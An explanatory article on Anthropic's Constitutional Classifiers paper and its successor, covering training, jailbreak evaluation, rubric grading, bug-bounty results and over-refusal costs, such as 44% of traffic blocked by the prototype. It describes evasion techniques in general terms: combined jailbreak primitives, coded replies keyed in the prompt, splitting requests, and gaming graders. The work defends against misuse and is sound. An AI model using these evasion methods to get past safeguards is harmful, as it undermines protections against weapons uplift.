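# Peter Lofgren and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers paper (2025)

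## What did the paper propose, and what was Lofgren's part in it?

Constitutional Classifiers are programs that screen the inputs and outputs of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and block exchanges on a forbidden subject. Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. The paper has 43 authors, including Peter Lofgren, and most of them are at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. According to the contribution statement, Lofgren and seven colleagues designed and implemented the automated evaluation pipelines.

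Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give an answer that its safety training should prevent. One common remedy is to train the model further on attacks that have worked. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that this did not generalise reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. They instead used separate programs placed around the model, without changing the model's own training.

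### Universal jailbreaks and the non-expert

The paper focuses on jailbreaks that do more than get a model to answer one harmful question once, because its authors were worried about *uplift*, where a model gives an untrained person the abilities of an expert. They believed significant uplift requires three conditions. The person must get accurate answers reliably, since a novice cannot check scientific claims. The model must help with the vast majority of the separate questions that arise. And the answers must be detailed and specific, because general knowledge is not enough to carry out a technical procedure.

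A universal jailbreak satisfies all three at once. Sharma and colleagues define it as a prompting approach, automated or not, that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and extracts highly detailed, specific and harmful information. It in effect gives its user a version of the model without safeguards.

A toy calculation in the paper's appendix helps show why breadth and detail matter so much. It treats a scientific project as a chain of steps that must all succeed. A step succeeds with probability 0.95 if the model's answer is as detailed as an unguarded model's, 0.5 if it has half the detail, and 0.05 otherwise. A ten-step project then succeeds about 60% of the time with fully detailed answers and about once in a thousand tries with half-detailed ones. The authors offer this only as an illustration. Real steps depend on one another and differ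 in difficulty, and a novice who gets a bad answer can often recover by asking again.

By this definition, a jailbreak that works on one question out of ten does not count as a failure of the defence. That is sensible if the attacker is a novice who needs all ten answers, but less so if the attacker is a trained chemist who is missing only one. "Constitutional Classifiers" therefore claims only that preventing universal jailbreaks would significantly reduce real-world CBRN risk once models are capable enough for that risk to be substantial.

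Anthropic also wanted such a defence because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of commitments about the safeguards that more capable models require. The authors did the work as part of those commitments. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the paper on 3 February, Anthropic explains that the policy allows it to deploy a more capable model if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that a jailbreak gets round those safeguards. The company hoped the classifiers could deal with this problem for models past the policy's CBRN capability threshold.

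The case arose within months. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), a briefing on jailbreaks by the policy organisation ARI, reports that Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 for its new model Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. That level is for models that may significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make CBRN weapons, and its protections include filters on what users can ask and what the model can answer.

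### What the record shows of Lofgren's part

A note on the paper's first page lists only the first and last blocks of authors as "core contributors", eight people at the front and three at the end. Lofgren is among the 32 in between, who are listed alphabetically, so his position doesn't show how much he did.

The statement of contributions near the end of the paper lists Lofgren, under "Evaluations", as one of eight people who "designed and implemented automated evaluation pipelines". These pipelines are the software that runs jailbreak attempts against a guarded model and grades its answers. Six of the eight are core contributors: Scott Goodfriend, Jesse Mu, Euan Ong, Alwin Peng, Mrinank Sharma and Meg Tong. The other two, Lofgren and Hoagy Cunningham, appear in the middle of the author list.

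Eight people share the credit, which doesn't specify who built which part. The paper separately credits related work to Ong and Tong, who developed the library of jailbreak transformations, and to Peng, Wei and Tong, who developed the dashboards that display results. Lofgren is not named in the entries for synthetic data, classifier training, external red teaming, supervision or writing.

Lofgren appears to have made no public statement about the work. The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (January 2026), does not list him as an author, and Anthropic did not name him as a member when it introduced its Safeguards Research Team after the first paper came out. Neither absence indicates what he did for the first paper. The only specific evidence of that is the one sentence under "Evaluations".

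### From a constitution to training data

Besides robustness, the authors wanted a defence that a company could run in practice. It had to add little cost and delay, let users read an answer while the model is still producing it, and seldom block a legitimate request. It also had to adapt quickly when attackers or threats changed, which is why the method starts from a written document.

The document is a constitution, which in this paper means a plain-language list of the kinds of content that are restricted and permitted. Anthropic had already used the word for Constitutional AI, a technique that trains a model to follow a list of principles. In the new method, the list divides content into classes, and the researchers use it to generate training examples. To cover a new threat, they edit the list, generate new examples and train again, without collecting data by hand.

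The constitution printed in the paper concerns chemical weapons. The half that defines harmful content covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, as well as getting around controls on dangerous chemicals. *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a later summary by Anthropic, gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making a Schedule 1 chemical.

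The harmless half is much longer. It covers ordinary chemistry, such as common medicines, cooking and school laboratory work, and everyday topics such as gardening tips and workout plans. The rest of it consists of crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such as phishing and counterfeiting. These count as harmless here because the classifiers cover only chemical weapons and leave other wrongdoing to the guarded model's own safety training. A few harmless entries share wording with the harmful list (for example, scaling up production, but in agriculture), presumably so that the classifiers do not learn to react to the words alone. Classifiers that the team trained without data from this half performed markedly worse.

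Once the constitution is written, a helpful-only model, one trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, writes questions that span the categories. It then writes harmful and harmless answers to each question. It occasionally refuses or strays from the subject, and such examples make the classifiers worse, so a second language model follows written instructions to filter out the refusals.

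The team then augments the data by translating the questions and answers into other languages, paraphrasing them, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, varying the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and combining several of these changes. The changes preserve the meaning, so the variants can keep the original's label. This lets the team train the classifiers on many versions of the same forbidden request.

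For its prototype, the team added a third source, automated red teaming, in which a language model attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asked it for new attacks. To get long attacks over several turns of conversation, they had the model outline the attack in stages and then fill in each one.

This source was hard to use because many of the generated attacks "succeeded" without extracting an answer to the original question. Training on all of these successes produced classifiers that blocked harmless prompts. The team then kept only attacks whose answers overlapped sufficiently with what a helpful-only model gives when asked directly, and balanced them with a nearly equal number of benign questions on the same dangerous topics. Together, the attacks and benign questions made up less than 2% of the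 training samples, and they improved the prototype's performance. The researchers left both out of the later system because they found that the benign questions were too similar to the harmful categories and blurred the boundary.

Finally, the classifiers need a pool of plainly harmless material to learn what ordinary use looks like. For this pool, the researchers used data from outside contractors and no conversations from actual Claude users. The paper omits some details of the procedure for security reasons, so an outside group could follow the outline but not reproduce the system exactly.

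### The input classifier and the output classifier

The team built both classifiers by fine-tuning language models, which means training existing models further for one task. It had earlier tried prompted classifiers, which are general models given written instructions to spot harmful content, and had outside partners attack them. Fine-tuning let the team repair weaknesses systematically, and a specialised model can also be cheaper to run.

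The input classifier checks the user's prompt before the guarded model answers it. A template places the entire input inside a description of the task and ends with the opening words of a verdict. The classifier, a language model, then predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), which labels the input harmful or harmless.

Streaming makes the output classifier's job harder. A chatbot normally displays its answer token by token as the model produces it, so a classifier that waited for the complete answer would either delay the display or produce its result after the user had read everything. The output classifier therefore has a *value head*, a small added layer that turns the model's internal state at each token into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer midway. Scoring each token takes little extra compute because the classifier can reuse its intermediate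 calculations from earlier tokens.

Sharma and colleagues tried both next-token prediction and a value head for the input and output classifiers. Next-token prediction did better on both, by a larger margin for inputs. They suggest that it draws more directly on what a language model has already learned, while a value head adds new parameters that may overfit. They still used a value head for outputs because it made streaming simpler to implement.

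To train the value head, take an answer $t_{1:T}$ of $T$ tokens, and let $y$ be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. After the first $T'$ tokens the classifier gives a probability $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$ that the complete answer is harmful. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

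The main part of the loss is the sum on the right, which adds up the binary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ at every token. This penalty is $-\log p$ for a harmful answer and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one. Each partial answer has the same label as the full answer, so an innocent-looking opening of a harmful answer counts as harmful, and the classifier learns how likely such openings are to lead to harmful answers. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$, the usual next-token prediction loss, is a regulariser that keeps the model from fitting the labels too narrowly, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

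The direct way to get a probability from the scores is to take the value head's raw score $z$ at the current token and map it to the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$. Each token then contributes its own training signal, and optimisation is stable. But this does not match how the classifier is used, because the system stops an answer as soon as one token's probability exceeds the threshold. Suppose a harmless answer gets probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 at three successive tokens, and the threshold is 0.5. Direct scoring counts only the second token as an error, but in a live chat the system stops there and the user never gets the rest.

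The alternative is the running maximum, the highest probability so far. In the example it runs 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, so the one false alarm costs the classifier at the third token as well, and the total penalty rises from about 1.5 to about 2.5. A classifier trained this way learns to raise its score only when it is confident about the whole answer, and the authors found that it performed better. The drawback is that the training signal reaches only the highest-scoring token, which can make optimisation unstable. So they blended the two:

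$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = (1-\omega)\,\sigma\big(z(t_{1:T'})\big) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma\big(z(t_{1:\tau})\big).$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0, which is pure direct scoring, and rises linearly to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. After that, the classifier trains on the running maximum, the rule it will use in operation.

The output classifier alone deals with many universal jailbreaks. Techniques such as many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with example exchanges, manipulate the input, but the harmful answer they produce is often still readable. Because the output classifier receives the answer without the prompt, an attacker can try to evade it by making the model reply in a code whose key is in the prompt. The team therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication or to make the output unintelligible to anyone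 who has not read the input. They compare the arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer has holes, and count the guarded model's own refusals as another layer. An attacker can still look for a request and an answer that each seem innocent on their own. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads outputs in the context of their inputs.

### Two systems under one name

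The paper reports on two main versions of the classifiers, and the difference matters for reading its results.

| | Prototype system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted subject | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons only |
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Model under guard | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
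| Automated red-teaming data | Included | Left out |
| Main test | Bug bounty with human attackers | Automated evaluations |

The bug bounty, a programme that paid outsiders for successful jailbreaks, tested the prototype, which the team had tuned for robustness even though this made it less useful to ordinary users. The paper's figures for low computing overhead and few refusals come from the improved system, which those attackers never faced. A third set of classifiers, built from Haiku but covering the prototype's broader subject, appears in one comparison that replays attacks from the bounty.

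Besides the smaller base model, the improved system had more training data, more kinds of augmentation, better training settings and newly calibrated thresholds. The paper is inconsistent about how the harmless constitution changed. The main text describes expanding an existing one, while the appendix lists explicitly including one as an improvement.

The team also started from a version of Haiku that had only been pretrained, without the later training that makes a model a polite and cautious assistant. In a comparison using the same data, this version made the best classifier of either kind. Sharma and colleagues say this is probably because safety training gives a model a broad definition of harm, separate from the constitution's. Such a model may treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous, although the constitution restricts only those connected with chemical weapons.

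## How do the automated evaluations decide that a jailbreak has worked?

An automated evaluation has to decide which of the guarded model's answers count as harmful. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), early studies often used string matching, which counted a response as a success if it did not begin with a listed refusal phrase. But a model can avoid those phrases and still tell the attacker nothing useful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu, Bowen and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods significantly overstated the effectiveness of jailbreaks compared with human judgement. Their explanation was that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable.

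The evaluations therefore needed a grader that measures how much information an answer contains. The evaluation team, which the paper lists as eight people including Lofgren, chose to compare each answer with the one a helpful-only model gives when asked the question directly.

### The attacks

The test set targets ten preset questions about chemical weapons. The team built the attacks from smaller parts, which the paper calls primitives. Some primitives come from published jailbreaks, and others from Anthropic's own attacks on prototype systems. The rest are text transformations, such as ciphers, translation and rewording by a language model. Combining even a few primitives produces many attacks. Twenty primitives, for example, give 380 ordered pairs. Sharma and colleagues advise others to combine jailbreaks in this way because the combinations are more likely to succeed.

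After several transformations, a prompt may no longer be a request for anything dangerous, so answering it would not be a failure of the defence. The team therefore ran the altered prompts on a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compared each answer with the same model's answer to the original question. They dropped the prompt if the two answers did not overlap enough. This removed prompts whose meaning had changed and prompts too garbled for even the helpful-only model to answer.

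Some of the remaining attacks use transformations that also appear in the classifiers' training data. To test the classifiers on unfamiliar material, the team held out a subset of 5,681 attempts built from primitives and transformations absent from training. The subset includes some entirely new jailbreaks and some designed to get around classifiers.

The output classifiers did better on held-out attacks than on familiar ones, and Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The prompts are new to the input classifier, but the answers they produce need not be new to the output classifier. The held-out set also seems to contain more jailbreaks that impair the guarded model, whose poor answers may look more suspicious.

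### From five answers to one rubric

For each question, the team collected five answers from a helpful-only model. A language model then listed the key phrases in each answer, grouped by topic. Each topic is worth one point and includes alternative wordings, or alternative methods that serve the same purpose. A typical answer yields 8 to 18 topics. A language model then merged the five lists into one rubric, keeping the topics that most of the answers shared and generally discarding those that appeared in only one or two.

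The instructions for these steps are meant to keep easy points out of the rubric. They exclude words from the question itself, since an answer could otherwise score by repeating the question. They also exclude phrases that a refusal might contain, and general or safety knowledge that isn't essential to the answer.

Even an answer from the helpful-only model usually covers only about two-thirds of the merged rubric. The team uses $\alpha$ for the average number of rubric topics that such an answer covers, and sets the pass mark for a jailbreak at

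$$\max\big(2,\ \lceil \alpha/4 \rceil\big)$$

topics, where $\lceil\ \rceil$ means rounding up. In the bug bounty, the mark was $\lceil \alpha/2 \rceil$.

Suppose the question were how to bake a loaf of bread, and the merged rubric had 13 topics, including the type of flour, the kneading time and the oven temperature. If the five reference recipes cover 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10 of these topics, $\alpha$ is 9. The automated evaluation requires at least a quarter of 9 (2.25), so three topics, while the bounty would require at least half (4.5), so five. A reply that gives only the flour, kneading time and oven temperature, and omits the yeast, would meet the automated evaluation's threshold but not the bounty's.

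That reply does not contain enough information to bake bread. The low mark is strict on the defence because it can count an answer as harmful even when it would help an attacker very little. It also raises the success rate against the model without classifiers, so it does not obviously favour either side of the comparison. The minimum of two topics matters only when $\alpha$ is four or less, because one matching topic would otherwise be enough.

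### Grading an answer

Many attacks ask the model to reply in a code or another language, which would defeat a grader that looks for key phrases. The pipeline uses two language models to deal with this. The first reads the attack prompt and writes instructions for decoding the reply. The second gets the instructions and the reply, but not the attack prompt, and rewrites the reply in plain English without adding, removing or correcting anything. Withholding the prompt presumably makes the second model less likely to answer the question itself, which would credit the attack with details that the guarded model never gave.

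A rubric grader, also a language model, then marks each topic as present or absent in the decoded reply. Synonyms and closely related concepts count, and repeating a topic does not raise the score. The grader is instructed to ignore any request for a high score in the reply. It must also read the whole reply, including unrelated text, because an attacker could hide an answer there.

Finally, a language model receives the question, the reply, the grader's marks and the required number of topics, and judges whether the reply materially answered the question. The team had found by manual review that its pipeline was marking some harmless outputs as harmful, and it reduced these errors by separating the counting from the final judgement. A separate prompted classifier filters out refusals, which never count as harmful.

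The bug bounty's grading had a higher pass mark than the automated evaluations but left out one check, the final verdict. A reply could therefore pass under either system and fail under the other.

### What the test found

Without classifiers, 86% of the attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had only its ordinary safety training. With the classifiers, fewer than 5% succeeded, according to the paper. The exact figure in Anthropic's announcement is 4.4%.

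The announcement describes a test on 10,000 synthetic prompts, while the paper describes one on held-out attempts, and its held-out subset has 5,681. It is therefore unclear whether the 4.4% includes attacks that resemble the training data. For either number of attempts, the usual formula gives a sampling error of about half a percentage point. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes the attempts are independent and these all derive from ten questions and a shared library of parts.

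The team also chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms. If the headline figure came from that same dataset, the test was easier than one on new attacks, but probably only slightly, because the team adjusted only two thresholds, one for each classifier.

A success rate per attempt doesn't show whether a universal jailbreak exists. Sharma and colleagues checked for one separately and found that no single transformation got answers to all ten questions. The result is encouraging, but it covers only the transformations in the team's library.

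The 4.4% figure is a success rate per attempt, not the chance that a persistent attacker eventually gets through. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, someone who made fifty of them on one question would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a novice might not recognise the good answer among the bad ones, but someone who makes many attempts can still have a much higher chance of success than 4.4%.

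The team compared the trained classifiers with three prompted ones, all based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One had only the instructions, another reasoned step by step before classifying, and the last also had 32 examples from the training data. The trained classifiers were more robust than all three, although they use the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding more examples generally helped but lengthened the prompt, and this approach does not readily support streaming.

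Robustness also rose consistently with classifier size. The team trained classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, with the same amount of data and the same settings, and measured how many attacks each caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. The larger input classifiers also lost less performance between familiar attacks and held-out ones, so the extra size helped them generalise somewhat. In separate experiments with Haiku classifiers, more training data improved robustness substantially. Adding more kinds of transformation to the data generally improved it too, though the team tested this with only a quarter of the training data.

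These evaluations mostly examined complete answers, so a classifier could score well even if it flagged a harmful answer only at the last sentence. To check for this, the team took about 10,000 outputs. The system blocked 96.7% of them. Where only the output classifier had stopped the attack, the team cut the answer where the score first passed the threshold. A language model then compared the truncated answers with helpful-only answers and judged 117 of the truncated ones harmful.

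That is 1.17% of all attempts. The share must be higher among answers that the output classifier stopped, because the 10,000 attempts also include attacks that the input classifier blocked before any answer began. Even if every unblocked attempt had produced a harmful answer, the total including leaks would be about 4.5%. Late blocking therefore seems to have been a modest problem in this system, if the language model judged the truncated answers correctly.

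Later tests of this kind have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers and counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the attack success rate.

### Replaying attacks from the bug bounty

The team measured the 86% only on prompts that work on a helpful-only model, so it does not represent the rate in ordinary use, or even among ordinary jailbreakers. A second test avoided this selection by using a random 10% of the prompts from the bug bounty. The team ran them on different versions of the system and graded the answers against the bounty's half-detail threshold.

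The helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of these prompts. Sharma and colleagues think the rate is this low because participants changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards, so even a model with no tendency to refuse did not provide what the rubric required. Safety training lowered the rate slightly, to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

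The 14% reported for the automated evaluation is the share of attacks that the safety-trained model blocked, while the 14% reported for the replay is the share that succeeded against such a model.

| | Automated evaluation | Replay of bounty prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Source of attacks | Library of combinable parts | Human participants |
| Selection | Only prompts that work on a helpful-only model | Random 10% sample |
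| Topics required | A quarter of $\alpha$, and at least two | Half of $\alpha$ |
| Classifiers | Improved system | Prototype system |
| Attack success with safety training alone | 86% | About 14% |
| Attack success with both classifiers | 4.4% | 0.5% |

The attacks, the pass mark and the restricted subject all differ between columns, so comparing the figures in the bottom row doesn't show that the prototype was about nine times as robust as its successor. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about the safety of AI systems rely on comparisons of this kind. Comparisons within a column are much more reliable. In the replay, for instance, the classifiers did far more than safety training to stop the same prompts.

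That comparison is also biased, because participants wrote these prompts while the prototype was blocking them. Many will be disguised requests that ordinary safety training was unlikely to recognise. The later Haiku classifiers, with the broader CBRN constitution, did even better on the same sample, but the participants had never tried to get past them. Sharma and colleagues warn that the results may not be fully representative.

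### What a rubric score can miss

A rubric score counts the topics a reply mentions but doesn't measure whether someone could follow the reply. In the bread example, a long essay on the history of baking could score three points by mentioning strong flour, kneading times and hot ovens, without containing a recipe. Longer replies have more chances to match the rubric, and they lose no points for padding.

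Sharma and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their rubrics sometimes failed to separate general information from specific instructions that would give a novice new abilities. They also found that many high-scoring answers from the bounty, where participants had learned to exploit the grading, lacked the context needed to act on them. The final verdict in the automated evaluation depends partly on context and practical usefulness, so it should catch some of these cases. But a language model still gives that verdict, guided mainly by the rubric.

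The rubric comes from five answers by a helpful-only model, so a reply that describes a correct but unusual method may score nothing, while one that repeats a common mistake of that model may score well. The rubric measures how closely a reply resembles an unguarded model's answer. This suits a test of whether the safeguards block what the model would otherwise say, but measuring real-world danger would require an expert to check the answers.

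Sharma and colleagues describe manual reviews, but they don't report how often their grader agreed with human judges. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends checking a grader's individual verdicts against independent labels, across several attacks, languages and styles of response. A correct overall success rate doesn't show that the individual verdicts are correct, because a grader that wrongly passes 20 replies in a thousand and wrongly fails another 20 will still report the right rate.

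The same paper advises keeping the final grader separate, where possible, from any evaluator that guides the attack. The team instead used its rubric process both to choose the test prompts and to grade the answers to them. If the grader scores a certain style of reply too highly, prompts that produce this style are more likely to enter the test set and then to count as successes. This could inflate the 86%. The effect on the 4.4% is harder to guess, because that style may be either easy or hard for the classifiers to block.

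The evaluations also gave the team a score to track while improving the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues recommend regression tests to check whether a new version has become vulnerable to one type of jailbreak while improving on average. They also recommend including real user traffic, so that a system doesn't gain robustness by becoming impractical. They caution that they did not test all of their advice in controlled experiments.

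Developers who repeatedly test a system on the same set of attacks may end up fitting it to those attacks. After another year of work on the classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues warned that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to such overfitting, and that regular attacks by people remain essential.

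## What did the protection cost in refused requests and computing?

The prototype system, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, a rate Sharma and colleagues call impractically high. Much of the later work went into blocking fewer harmless requests without letting more attacks through.

### Fewer harmless requests blocked

The team moved to a smaller base model to cut computing costs, and it expanded the harmless constitution and recalibrated the thresholds to reduce false alarms. It separately tested the effect of the harmless constitution by training classifiers on the fixed pool of benign conversations but without the examples generated from that constitution. Including those examples improved robustness by over 40%.

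Harmless examples probably help catch attacks because the team chose its thresholds under caps on false alarms. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry can stay under those caps only with a high threshold, which lets more attacks through. The team also tried removing ordinary chemistry, crimes unrelated to chemistry, and everyday topics from the list, one at a time. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. In preliminary experiments, the team reduced false alarms further by adding categories that an earlier version had wrongly blocked, then retraining.

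The classifiers had to stay within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, they could raise the false-positive rate for multi-turn conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model, and the rate for single-turn queries could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, they could raise the rate by at most 5 percentage points.

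The team then tested the improved system on 5,000 conversations sampled at random from Claude.ai's free and paying users. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The prompted classifiers it used for comparison all caused larger increases.

According to Anthropic's announcement, the rise was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero. The error bars treat the two refusal rates as coming from separate samples, even though the classifiers can only add to the model's own refusals. If all 19 were additional blocks, the rise across all traffic would plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

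The 0.38 points in the abstract also apply only to classifiers for chemical weapons. When the team used the improved method with the bug bounty's broader CBRN constitution, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times as high. That rate is the better one to compare with the prototype's 44%, because both systems covered the same subject, and it is about 25 times lower.

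### The cost to people who ask about chemistry

Most people never ask a chatbot about chemistry, so an average over all traffic hides the effect on those who do. The team therefore used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find chemistry conversations in WildChat and sampled 1,000 of them. The guarded model itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. This nearly doubled the refusal rate, and the 3.4-point increase was about nine times the increase on general traffic.

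The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. These are exam questions, so a working chemist wouldn't necessarily have a quarter of her requests blocked. But the higher rate suggests that the classifiers have trouble telling advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry, and the people with the most legitimate use for detailed answers are likely to be blocked most often.

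Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors to the classifiers' limited ability, because larger classifiers generally made fewer of them at equal robustness. But they measured this trend with the detection rate fixed at only 20%, so it may not hold at the much higher rate a working system needs. Larger classifiers also take more computing power to run.

### Where the 23.7% comes from

The improved system added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model. The team estimated this from token counts and Anthropic's developer prices. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer was 607. The input classifier reads the whole input and produces one token, while the output classifier reads the answer and produces none.

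Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet at \$3 per million input tokens and \$15 per million output tokens, and kept that price for the October 2024 version. According to a later note in Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Haiku cost \$0.80 and \$4 from 3 December 2024. With these prices, the overhead is

$$\frac{0.80\,(N+M) + 4}{3N + 15M} \approx 23.8\%,$$

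which matches the published figure almost exactly.

| | Tokens read | Tokens produced | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 19,323 | 607 | 6.71 cents |
| Input classifier (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 19,323 | 1 | 1.55 cents |
| Output classifier (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 607 | 0 | 0.05 cents |

Nearly all of the extra cost comes from having a second model read the long input, so the overhead depends on how long the input is relative to the answer. For a question and an answer of 500 tokens each, the overhead would be about 9%, because most of the guarded model's cost comes from writing the answer. With very long inputs, it approaches 27%, the ratio of the second model's input price to the guarded model's.

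The overhead also depends on those prices. Haiku had previously cost \$1 and \$5, as the software developer Willison noted in *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%*. At that price, the overhead of the same classifiers would have been about 30%. With classifiers as expensive as Sonnet, like the prototype's, it would have been about 89% on the same traffic.

The estimate assumes that the fixed instructions around each prompt are cached and cost nothing to process again, and that the output classifier runs once on the complete answer rather than during streaming. It also uses prices instead of actual computing costs, which only Anthropic knows, and leaves out any delay for the user.

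"Constitutional Classifiers" (2025) presents the added refusals and computing as low enough for the method to be practical. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the 2025 paper, wrote that these same increases had made the method less viable to deploy.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, began by describing more attacks on the two-classifier design. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or disguise the answer from an output classifier that wasn't given the prompt.

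The team responded with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes it. This needed no special training because the existing input classifier did it well. But the exchange classifier used about 50% more computing than the team's re-implementation of the older design, which used a smaller model to check outputs.

To reduce computing, the team arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small one screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger one, which determines whether to block them. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a second check. About 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier. Together, the cascade, a newer base model and more efficient software cut computing by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. The small classifier accounted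 for about 77% of the remaining computing because it still processed every exchange.

The final version replaces that first stage with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses the guarded model's internal activations, which are numbers the model already computes as it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score $z_t$ at token $t$. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

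The team averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word could not trigger a block. It also changed the loss function, so that the probe need not score the innocent opening of a harmful answer as harmful. The new loss gives each position a weight that depends on its averaged score $\bar z_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

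The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores, and the team set it to 1. If a harmful answer gets scores of −3, −3 and 3 at three positions, the last position has over 99% of the weight, so the low scores at the first two add almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless answer, a confident false alarm is weighted just as heavily, so it adds a large penalty. This loss worked better for the probe than the running maximum or the blend from the first paper.

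When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On stored attacks, their scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did. But the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists depend on the second stage to correct these errors.

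### How much better is the new system?

The team had human red teamers attack each version and counted the *high-risk vulnerabilities* they found. An attack qualified if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high on a rubric as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Relative compute cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | Production refusals |
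|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (re-implemented) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computation relative to their own exchange classifier. Relative to the re-implemented older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Neither figure is a direct comparison with the January 2025 system. If that system's 23.7% overhead fell by the same proportion as the re-implemented one's, it would be below 1%, but the models and prices have changed too much for this to be more than a rough guide.

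The new system flagged 0.05% of production queries between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial in which classifiers run on live traffic without affecting users. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.38%, although the paper compares them, because the earlier figure is a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals across conversations, which can each contain many queries. The older design, re-implemented and measured on production traffic, refused 0.073%. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than the final system.

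Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They took 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Four attacks on the re-implemented older system did, after an average of 27 hours of work.

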